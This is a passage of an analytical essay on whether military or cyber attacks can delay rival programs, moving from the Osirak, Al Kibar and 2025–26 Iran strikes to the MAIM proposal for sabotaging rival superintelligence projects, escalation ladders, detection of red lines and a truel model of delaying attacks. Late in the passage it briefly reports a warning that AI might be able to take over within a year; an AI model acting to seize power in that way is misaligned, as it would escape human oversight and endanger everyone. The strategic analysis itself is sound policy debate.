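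Amos Yadlin flew in the raid on Osirak and headed Israeli military intelligence during the raid on Al Kibar. In an article on whether to attack Iran, he wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this at best deeply misleading, because it leaves out what Iraq did in the ten years after Osirak. Yadlin's claim holds for Syria, but Syria was in a civil war from 2011, and for several years the government didn't control the area around Al Kibar. The war, more than the raid, may have kept Syria from trying again later.

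### Iran since June 2025

Unlike Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, Iran had already mastered enrichment when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. Its nuclear program had survived Stuxnet and the killing of several of its scientists. The bombing lasted 12 days, and the United States joined on June 22 with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. President Trump said the main sites had been "obliterated", but officials gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed the program.

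| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, director general of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | July 2025 | One to two years |

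These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A state can set up a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden hall much faster than it can rebuild a large plant. The officials also had political reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage.

Nobody will find out which estimate was right, because the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that one of Trump's aims was to ensure Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The new war also damaged nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but American strikes continued in July.

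In August 2026, officials and nuclear experts thought the US-Israeli strikes had significantly slowed Iran's nuclear program but not eliminated it, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The biggest unknown is what happened to the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That is enough for ten bombs if enriched further, based on the IAEA's measure of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

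The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms of Iran's uranium may be buried at Isfahan. That alone would be enough for six bombs. Up to 80 kilograms may be at the Fordow enrichment plant, and the rest is probably at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran wouldn't need heavy transport to move it. Ynet reports that American intelligence agencies think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stockpile through a narrow opening.

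Iran needs working centrifuges and somewhere to make the metal parts to turn this uranium into a bomb, and the bombing hit facilities for both. The length of the delay depends on what Iran has rebuilt or hidden. Inspectors don't know, because Iran hasn't let them into any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In a confidential report on November 13, 2026, the agency said it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA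 to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran had no known nuclear weapon in early December 2026, nearly 18 months after the first strikes. But American intelligence had already judged in March 2025 that Iran wasn't building one, so this doesn't prove that the strikes prevented a bomb.

### Did the attacks slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Kreps and Fuhrmann published a second study in 2011, on whether the attacks had worked. It covers 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and separates peacetime attacks from those made during a war between states. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. The wartime attacks did worse, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were.

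Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, on Osirak and Al Kibar, so their finding about such attacks rests on very little evidence. Scholars also still disagree about Osirak. The wartime finding rests on more cases, but several come from the same two wars in Iran and Iraq. The study is more useful for explaining why attacks fail than for predicting how long a delay will last.

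It also found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they are hardest to justify under international law. The simulated attacks on AI compute likewise worked best when the attacker had the least evidence that it needed to strike.

### Why some setbacks lasted

The cases differ in how advanced the program was, who supplied it and what happened after the bombs fell.

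| Case | Program when attacked | Outside suppliers | Afterward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One unfinished reactor | France refused to rebuild it | Secret expansion | Close to a bomb ten years later |
| Iraq, 1991 | Many sites, some unknown to the attackers | Trade embargo | Defeat and inspections | No restart by 2003 |
| Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | North Korea | Civil war from 2011 | No known restart |
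| Iran, 2025–26 | Several sites and a large uranium stockpile | Little outside help needed | More strikes, no access to bombed sites | Slowed, but nobody knows by how much |

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends heavily on how far the program has advanced. A state that has just begun may decide that starting again isn't worthwhile. A state that has mastered every step can rebuild faster, and has more people and money committed to the project. Attacks on programs in between have mixed results. This pattern is uncertain, because after the two raids on single reactors, Syria apparently gave up while Iraq expanded its program. American and Chinese AI companies are far past the early stage. They already know how to train leading models, and would still know how after a strike.

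A setback can last longer if outside suppliers refuse to replace what was destroyed. After 1981, Saudi Arabia was willing to help pay for a new Iraqi reactor, but France wouldn't build one. Iraq still bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. Iran no longer depends as much on foreign help. Among AI programs, Russia's is most like Iraq's nuclear program after 1981, because Russia can't easily replace lost Nvidia chips.

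An attacker can also extend a delay by striking again. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material Germany needed for its reactor research. The raid delayed production by only a few months. When Germany then tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of the country, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the shipment. The Allies could keep attacking because they knew where Germany's heavy water came from. If the target hides its new sites, the attacker may not know where to strike next, as with Iran's missing enrichment plant. Repeated strikes can also provoke retaliation against the attacker's side. In the 2026 war, Iran struck Amazon's data centers within days.

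Inspections after a defeat had the most lasting effect in these cases. Inspectors can find sites that bombers missed and stay to see whether anyone rebuilds them. But Iraq let them in because it had lost a war and its government wanted the embargo lifted. Bombing without a defeat has tended to push inspectors out. Iraq hid its work from them after 1981, and Iran closed its bombed sites to them in 2025.

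The target's resolve is the hardest of these to predict. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya all offered at some point to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States, so even a determined program may be open to bargaining. But in July 2026, American intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, Iran's case for building a bomb might even have been growing stronger, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

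Iraq could greatly expand its nuclear program after the attack on Osirak because the program had been small. The United States and China already spend enormous sums on AI, so neither could multiply its effort 17-fold after an attack. They could still move chips from other uses to their leading developers. By the formula above, if an attack set back a program with 12 months of work left by five months, the program would have to work about 42% faster to finish on time.

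## Is the threat of a delay enough to deter?

An attack that only delays a rival may still be useful as a threat. If a state expects to lose a year of work whenever it tries to pull far ahead in AI, it may decide not to try. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI.

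### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons too quickly for any rival to defend itself, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. It could also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. They conclude that a great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait for it to succeed. They think the United States and China are already in this position, and they want the two governments to manage it deliberately.

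Under the proposal, a state would first spy on a threatening project, then covertly degrade its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down. Governments would also discuss which projects they wouldn't tolerate, put data centers in rural areas where a strike would kill fewer people, and eventually verify what the other side is doing.

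All this assumes that sabotage is relatively easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. A company could protect itself, but only by spending time and money it would rather spend on better models. These are good reasons to think a state could do some damage, but they are weaker evidence of how long it would last. Yandex had its main services back three weeks after the first strike.

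The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need them all, because the threatened state acts before its rival succeeds instead of retaliating afterward.

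| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a missile | AI improves gradually, so no single step calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and vague lines can deter too |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | A state could hide a project, or outsiders could misjudge how capable its AI is | States can negotiate transparency and verification |
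| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would do it |
| The victim can still retaliate | Nobody knows whether this would hold for attacks with advanced AI | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| The strike almost certainly works | Companies can rebuild data centers or train elsewhere | Holding off superintelligence for some years would be enough |

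In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison looks weaker now, because the United States and Israel bombed Iran again five months later and inspectors still can't enter the bombed sites.

### How long would the delay have to be?

MAIM doesn't require knocking a rival out of the AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts a shorter delay, counting sabotage as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months.

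A delay can be worth imposing even if the threat of it is not enough to deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique of MAIM, that a state that halts its program to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would lose in the attack, so it might as well take the risk.

Suppose that holding back would cost a state *h* months of progress. If it races instead, its rival attacks successfully with probability *q* and delays it by *d* months. Leaving aside any other damage, the threat deters only if

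*q* × *d* > *h*.

A 50% chance of losing six months is an expected loss of three months. A state facing that threat wouldn't agree to a one-year slowdown, because it would then be certain to lose twelve. It might agree to give up one especially alarming way of working if that delayed it by only two months.

This is roughly how Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection. They would tie the threat to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A rival determined to build superintelligence would then have a reason to choose slower and less risky methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection.

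The attacker would have to threaten more than a delay to win larger concessions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why using an old distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the plan will leave it worse off even if it succeeds. Sabotage that only slows a program is weak denial, so MIRI expects a state that relies on MAIM to drift toward punishment and threaten targets outside the AI program. Those threats are more frightening but also more likely to lead to war.

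MIRI bases its doubts partly on war games. Players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly, an outcome this report calls degradation. MIRI admits that the sample is small, but it hasn't seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development.

Whether repeated sabotage can contain a rival depends on how fast that rival is moving. If the rival would progress *k* times as fast as the attacker when left alone, the attacker has to keep it stopped for a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the time to prevent the rival's lead from growing. If the rival is 10% faster, that is about one month in every eleven, which an occasional successful cyberattack might achieve. If it is ten times faster because AI does its research, that is nine months in every ten. Short delays would stop being enough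 once the rival crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer.

### When an attack pays

A threat works only if the rival believes that the state would carry it out, which it is unlikely to do unless it expects to gain. Let *p* be the chance that the attack works, *d* the months it gains, *v* the value of each month to the attacker, *q* now the chance of retaliation, and *L* the harm that retaliation would do. The attack pays only if

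*p* × *v* × *d* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working and a 25% chance of provoking retaliation. If success would delay the rival by six months, the attack is worthwhile only if the attacker would accept the retaliation in exchange for a guaranteed delay of twelve months. If success would delay the rival by one month, the guaranteed delay falls to two months. A state might take either risk if it expected a cyberattack in return, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting a nuclear war for a delay of two months.

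The best-known study of this problem, also from RAND, is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting and applied them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. MAIM mostly concerns the second kind of attack.

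The inequality may explain part of the difference. A state that already has AGI may expect its attacks to work more often and its defenses to weaken the response, so *p* is higher and *q* × *L* is lower. It can also strike again whenever the rival recovers. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent, perhaps only once, and may gain just a few months.

Beliefs matter as much as the real balance of power, because *v* is whatever the attacker's leaders think it is. In its summary of the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI says the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Briefing a government on superintelligence may therefore lead it to take safety more seriously, but may also make it more willing to attack.

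### Why a few months could still be worth a lot

So far, each month of delay has had the same value. That may be badly wrong if the race has a lock-in point. Suppose the leader is *G* months ahead and can lock in its advantage only if it reaches superintelligence at least *M* months before anyone else. A delay of *d* months prevents lock-in if

*G* − *d* < *M*.

If a rival has a seven-month lead and needs six months, a two-month delay is enough to deny it the lead it needs. If it needs only one month, even a five-month delay is too short. The value of a short delay therefore depends heavily on *M*, the lead the rival needs, and the attacker has to decide without knowing it.

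The best argument for taking threats of delay seriously is that China's leaders might see delay as a matter of survival. If they believed that an American monopoly would end their rule, and that a two-month delay would prevent it, they might accept great danger to get those two months. But they might also regard the worst retaliation as no better than American domination. An attack would then make sense only if it were more likely to prevent domination than to provoke that retaliation. If an attack has a 50% chance of working, and the delay it causes has a 20% chance of being long enough, it has a 10% chance of preventing domination, so the chance of the worst retaliation would have to be below 10%.

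Waiting to attack until the rival is near the threshold doesn't clearly help the attacker. Each month of delay is worth more then, but an attack causes fewer months of delay, as in the simulated strikes on computing capacity.

Stopping the leader for six months also might not erase a six-month lead, because the follower in Gan's scenario slows down as it runs out of things to copy. The attacker would gain more from the delay if it also used the time to negotiate, improve its defenses or prepare another attack.

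### Can a state see the red line?

A state that wants to attack just before its rival crosses a threshold has to know how close the rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Intelligence agencies can count chips and photograph data centers, but a better algorithm doesn't show up in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek was not a secret organization. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before analysts understand them, and analysts have many laboratories to watch in each country. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy who looks for signs of superintelligence may also steal the means to build it.

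According to Arnold, a state might miss a real breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for one. His example of the second error is an American agency that sees China stockpiling advanced chips and assumes the worst, when China is really preparing a national cloud service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large project in twenty is an attempt at recursion, and spies recognize 90% of these attempts but also raise the alarm over 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly identify 45 and wrongly accuse 95. About two alarms in three would be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would waste most of its attacks and risk a war each time. Better intelligence would help, but the problem is hard to avoid when such attempts are rare.

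MIRI also objects that a state could approach full automation of AI research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and that share may rise smoothly. Drawing the red line earlier, at models that could automate research, doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming will usually get better at AI research too. MIRI adds that even developers can't reliably predict these abilities, and that they can extend them after training.

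Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same example against MAIM. They read the American nuclear policy of 2018 as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and ask whether China would dare to sabotage American AI given that policy. If vague threats do deter, they may do more to prevent sabotage of data centers than to restrain the companies that own them.

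Inspections would make the line easier to see, but MIRI considers the proposed way of getting them circular. A state is supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage, yet without access it can't tell which projects to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with spying and expand verification later, once deterrence has given them a reason to cooperate. This could work between governments that are already talking, but it doesn't explain what a state should do during the first crisis, before anyone has agreed to inspections.

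MIRI would solve the problem by moving the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in one place. Outsiders can watch both more easily than they can watch research. But a government would have to hold back a lot of useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and the leading countries passed any such line long ago.

### Would a state risk war?

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the United States leads and China attacks.

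| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. By this estimate, MAIM would probably not work, and its failure could mean war rather than a return to the ordinary race. Delaney presents the numbers as one person's judgment, but with them written out, readers can see where they disagree.

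The second claim covers very different actions. Delaney lists, roughly from least to most severe, cyberattacks, covert physical sabotage, frequent assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. China is much more likely to try the milder ones. The last could set AI back by years, but it would require China to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear power.

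China has other ways to avoid domination. If its laboratories can stay within a few months of American ones, or steal the best American model late in the race, it doesn't need to attack. Delaney counts this as a reason for restraint, though China's shortage of chips would limit what it could do with a stolen model. Russia can't follow so closely, and Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests Russia may have more reason to attack than China does.

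For now, governments treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The 2026 attacks on Amazon and Yandex made data centers more familiar targets, but only in wars that had already begun. Sites inside the United States and China are safer, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects their location to protect them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

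Even a state willing to go to war might not be able to destroy enough targets. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit fewer targets if the leader trained its best models at a handful of sites, as the largest campuses suggest it might. But hitting only those sites would gain the attacker less time, since the leader could move its work to chips elsewhere.

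### Vulnerable or resilient?

Mazarr worries mainly that MAIM would make war more likely. If two countries each threaten to strike when the other gets too close, both will study every new data center for signs of danger. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold argues that this balance might break down because each government fears that the other is about to attack and knows that the other fears the same, so both have a reason to go first.

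The threat could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. Mazarr says a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack arrives may be able to block it. If so, states would have a reason to work faster and hide their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. They argue that any state that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage, with or without a doctrine. Red lines and regular talks, in their view, should make it less likely to act on a bad guess. This is a fair answer if states already have that fear, but Mazarr doubts that they do. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a long competition in which adoption counts as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, over many steps, with no single moment that would justify a strike. If that is right,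 a public doctrine of preventive sabotage might lead governments to look for such a moment.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Under this alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and make both its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt. The purpose is to recover what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side knew it could still respond after a first strike.

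Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI, so that it could get through the transition whoever was ahead. It would not try to win the race or slow it. A later RAND paper, summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, proposes spending money now to keep more options open. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy includes better information about foreign computing capacity, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

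These strategies conflict with MAIM over how well a state should protect its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against fortifying them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want American companies to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that China could monitor their work and sabotage it without bombs. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and other governments to get in.

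Protection reduces *p* and *d* in the inequality above. If an attack that used to delay the leader by six months now delays it by one week, a rival gains very little from attacking and should be less tempted. But a rival that still expects to be dominated may switch to a heavier attack or strike before the defenses are ready. Protection therefore works best alongside some reassurance about what the leader would do with its lead. Delaney points out that this reassurance is difficult to give, since a state that dominated the world could break its promises.

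### Planning to stop China

The debate became more public in August 2026. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considered what Washington and Beijing might do as AGI approached. Stokes recommended an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might try to keep China from reaching it. Stokes also recommended that the United States prepare to copy or steal the technology if China got there first, and open diplomatic channels on the subject. Three months earlier, the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up further talks.

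Stokes considered ways a state that was behind could infiltrate the leader's facilities or attack them through the internet, and thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes also considered bombing data centers, but called it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as a French news site reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

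The reaction focused mostly on the proposal to strike Chinese data centers. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), presented the idea as extremely reckless because it would use a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and would turn a technological competition into a shooting war. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automatically generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, described the proposal as widely criticized. Wilkins mocked it and wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but Stokes only supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, to think through the consequences.

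The recommendation is also milder than the headlines suggest. Officials could easily conclude from an exercise that no available strike would gain enough time to justify a war. But a foreign government can't see the conclusions of a secret exercise, and may notice only that American officials are practicing attacks on its data centers.

Another reason for caution, according to Stokes, is that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate its rivals. It would have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which takes time and might not work. If the United States could still respond during that period, it would lose less by letting China get AGI first, and each month of delay would be worth less than MAIM assumes. Stokes also doubts that AGI is China's overriding goal, though it is for many Silicon Valley companies.

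### Less time to respond

Climbing an escalation ladder takes time because the attacker has to detect the project, decide what it means, make a threat, and wait for an answer before going further. If each step took three months, the process would take a year. Hendrycks and Khoja think that is realistic, because in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to.

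Several forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, after the AI evaluator METR published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slowed development. If the leading company then failed to make its AI safe, avoiding catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, that AI might be able to take over within a similar period. It also covers many skeptics.

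If these forecasts are right, Washington and Beijing have little time to agree on red lines, let alone build an inspection system. A government that discovered a recursion halfway through might skip the early steps of the ladder, because a cyberattack followed by three months of diplomacy would use up the time it had left. Fast progress makes each month of delay more valuable, which makes the heavier attacks more tempting, and it also leaves less time to check whether the alarm is real.

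Others would use a delay to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that reducing the risk from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause American AI research soon and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down to buy time.

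A delay can buy time for safety work even if it doesn't deter China. If the United States needs 18 months for that work and leads China by seven, it has to slow China by 11 months. But China would have reasons to respond. If it answered with sabotage that set back safety research at American laboratories by a few months, the United States would have to delay China by that much longer.

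## What happens to a truel when shots only delay?

A state that slows its rivals to gain time can expect them to slow it in return. This differs from an ordinary truel, where a player who is hit is out of the game and can't shoot back. When hits only delay, a player who never fired may gain the most from the exchange.

### The truel as a race

Three hypothetical powers, X, Y and Z, are racing to the same threshold, such as superintelligence. Left alone, X would get there in 24 months, Y in 30 and Z in 48. A hit delays the target by 12 months. It also delays the shooter by 3, because an attack takes people, money and computing capacity from the shooter's own program. Every shot hits, everyone sees it, and the delays add up. The numbers are illustrative, though X's six-month lead over Y is close to America's average lead over China.

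| | X arrives | Y arrives | Z arrives | Z's distance from first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shoots | 24 | 30 | 48 | 24 months |
| Y hits X | 36 | 33 | 48 | 15 months |
| X hits back | 39 | 45 | 48 | 9 months |
| Y hits X again | 51 | 48 | 48 | Level with Y |
| X hits back again | 54 | 60 | 48 | Z leads by 6 months |

Y hits X first and takes the lead. X hits back and regains its six-month lead over Y, but both have now been delayed by 15 months. Z, which has done nothing, is now 9 months behind the leader instead of 24. If X and Y hit each other again, Z takes the lead.

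If shots removed their targets, X could never shoot back. Y would arrive in month 33, 15 months ahead of Z, and only Z could still shoot at Y.

More generally, if a hit delays the target by h months and the shooter by c months, the shooter gains h − c months on the target. Here that is 9 months, enough for Y to close a 6-month gap. A full exchange delays each side by h + c months, here 15. A third power that starts G months behind the leader therefore needs more than G / (h + c) exchanges to take the lead. For Z that is 24 / 15 = 1.6, so it needs two. Russia, if it is three years behind, would need three.

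This assumes that Z keeps its own pace while the leaders fight, but Z may slow down too if it learns from their models. If Z lost one month for every two that X lost, the first exchange would delay Z until month 55.5, leaving it 16.5 months behind X instead of 9.

### Who would shoot?

Y has little reason to fire if it expects X to fire back once and both then stop, because Y would lose 15 months and still be second. Y might fire anyway if it thought X couldn't identify the attacker or would be afraid to escalate.

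X's retaliation makes sense only if X cares about coming first. After Y's hit, X would finish in month 36, and hitting back would push that to month 39. A government would willingly accept a three-month delay if it feared Y's victory, but not if it just wanted the technology soon.

The possibility of retaliation also makes a truce easier to keep. Bossert and colleagues found that when all the players in a truel fire at once, peace can be stable, but only if they can make an agreement that somebody enforces. In a race where attacks only delay, the victim can enforce the agreement because it survives to retaliate. *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler's 2015 survey of the economics literature, reports that people in laboratory experiments retaliate against saboteurs and that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage.

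But the victim has to know who attacked, which makes covert cyberattacks a problem. The survey also describes an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo in which players could retaliate against retaliation, and the damage could escalate. X and Y could escalate in the same way. Once Y has hit X twice, no single shot can put X back in front, because whichever rival X hits, the other arrives first.

### Lock-in before the target recovers

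A delay can amount to removal in two ways. Either the shooter reaches lock-in before the target recovers, or hits come so often that each one sets the target back by at least the time until the next.

Suppose first that a power locks in its lead by reaching the threshold at least three months before anyone else. Y waits until just before month 24 and then hits X. Y is now due in month 33 and X in month 36, so X has nine months to hit back. If it does, X arrives in month 39 and Y in month 45, and X locks in its lead. If X needs ten months to prepare that strike, Y reaches the threshold three months before X, and the 12-month delay to X becomes permanent.

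If lock-in takes a six-month lead, Y can't achieve it with a single hit. But X was due exactly six months before Y and would have locked in its lead if Y had done nothing, so the shot can save Y without removing X. To lock in its own lead, Y would have to fire twice without anyone firing back. It would then arrive in month 36, a year before X and Z.

Even a permanent lead removes X only if Y can also stop X from shooting back. A permanent commercial monopoly wouldn't do that.

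### Can anyone lock in a lead?

The case for lock-in depends on AI speeding up its own development. If the first power to cross the threshold can do research ten times as fast, a three-month head start equals 30 months of progress at the old speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) goes further and assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, since the winner would dominate every field from research to warfare. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases MAIM on a similar fear.

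*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning would bring that kind of dominance. Rivals could steal the winning model and catch up. A small step in capability might not be enough for dominance. Rivals who saw that one power was about to win could also sabotage its program or attack it. This last objection matters most here, because a leader that expects to lose a year whenever it gets close can't count on finishing.

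If superintelligence arrives in many uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, there may be no single point at which a power reaches it, and "X arrives in month 24" doesn't mean much.

There is some historical evidence against lock-in. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still built its own. America's lead in AI hasn't grown beyond rivals' reach since 2023 either. But a nuclear bomb can't design a better bomb, and for most of the time since 2023 people did nearly all the AI research. Neither case shows what would happen once AI did the research, so a state deciding whether to shoot has to guess.

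### Hits that keep coming

An attacker that can't count on lock-in could instead keep hitting X. Suppose X has 24 months of work left, each hit stops that work for 12 months, and the first hit comes at the start.

| Time between hits | Share of the time X can work | X arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Two thirds | Month 36 |
| 24 months | Half | Month 48 |
| 16 months | A quarter | Month 96 |
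| 12 months or less | None | Never, while the hits continue |

Hitting X every 16 months instead of every 24 doubles the time it needs to reach its goal, and hitting it every 12 months stops it from ever getting there. An attacker who falls just short of that rate delays X for a long time but does not remove it. X can also escape removal by recovering faster. If it recovered from each hit in six months instead of 12, annual attacks would leave it working half the time, and it would reach its goal in month 48.

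Firing also delays Y. If Y fires at X once a year, in months 0, 12, 24 and 36, it loses 12 months itself and arrives in month 42, which is still six months before Z. But X can shoot back, and if it also fires once a year, neither makes progress and Z wins in month 48. Frequent hits therefore remove X from the race only if X can't reply at a similar rate.

All the powers might also hold each other back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, of which MAIM is one version, and says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the others were building. With three powers, each has to watch two others, and two that exhaust themselves sabotaging each other may miss what the third is doing.

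### Why harming one rival helps the others

Economists have studied sabotage among competitors, usually employees, since the 1980s. If a company promotes whoever performs best, an employee can get ahead by working harder or by making a colleague look worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when rewards depend on such comparisons, smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behavior.

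The basic model in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey explains why. A contestant adds sabotage until the next bit costs as much as it is worth:

increase in the chance of winning × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = cost of the extra sabotage.

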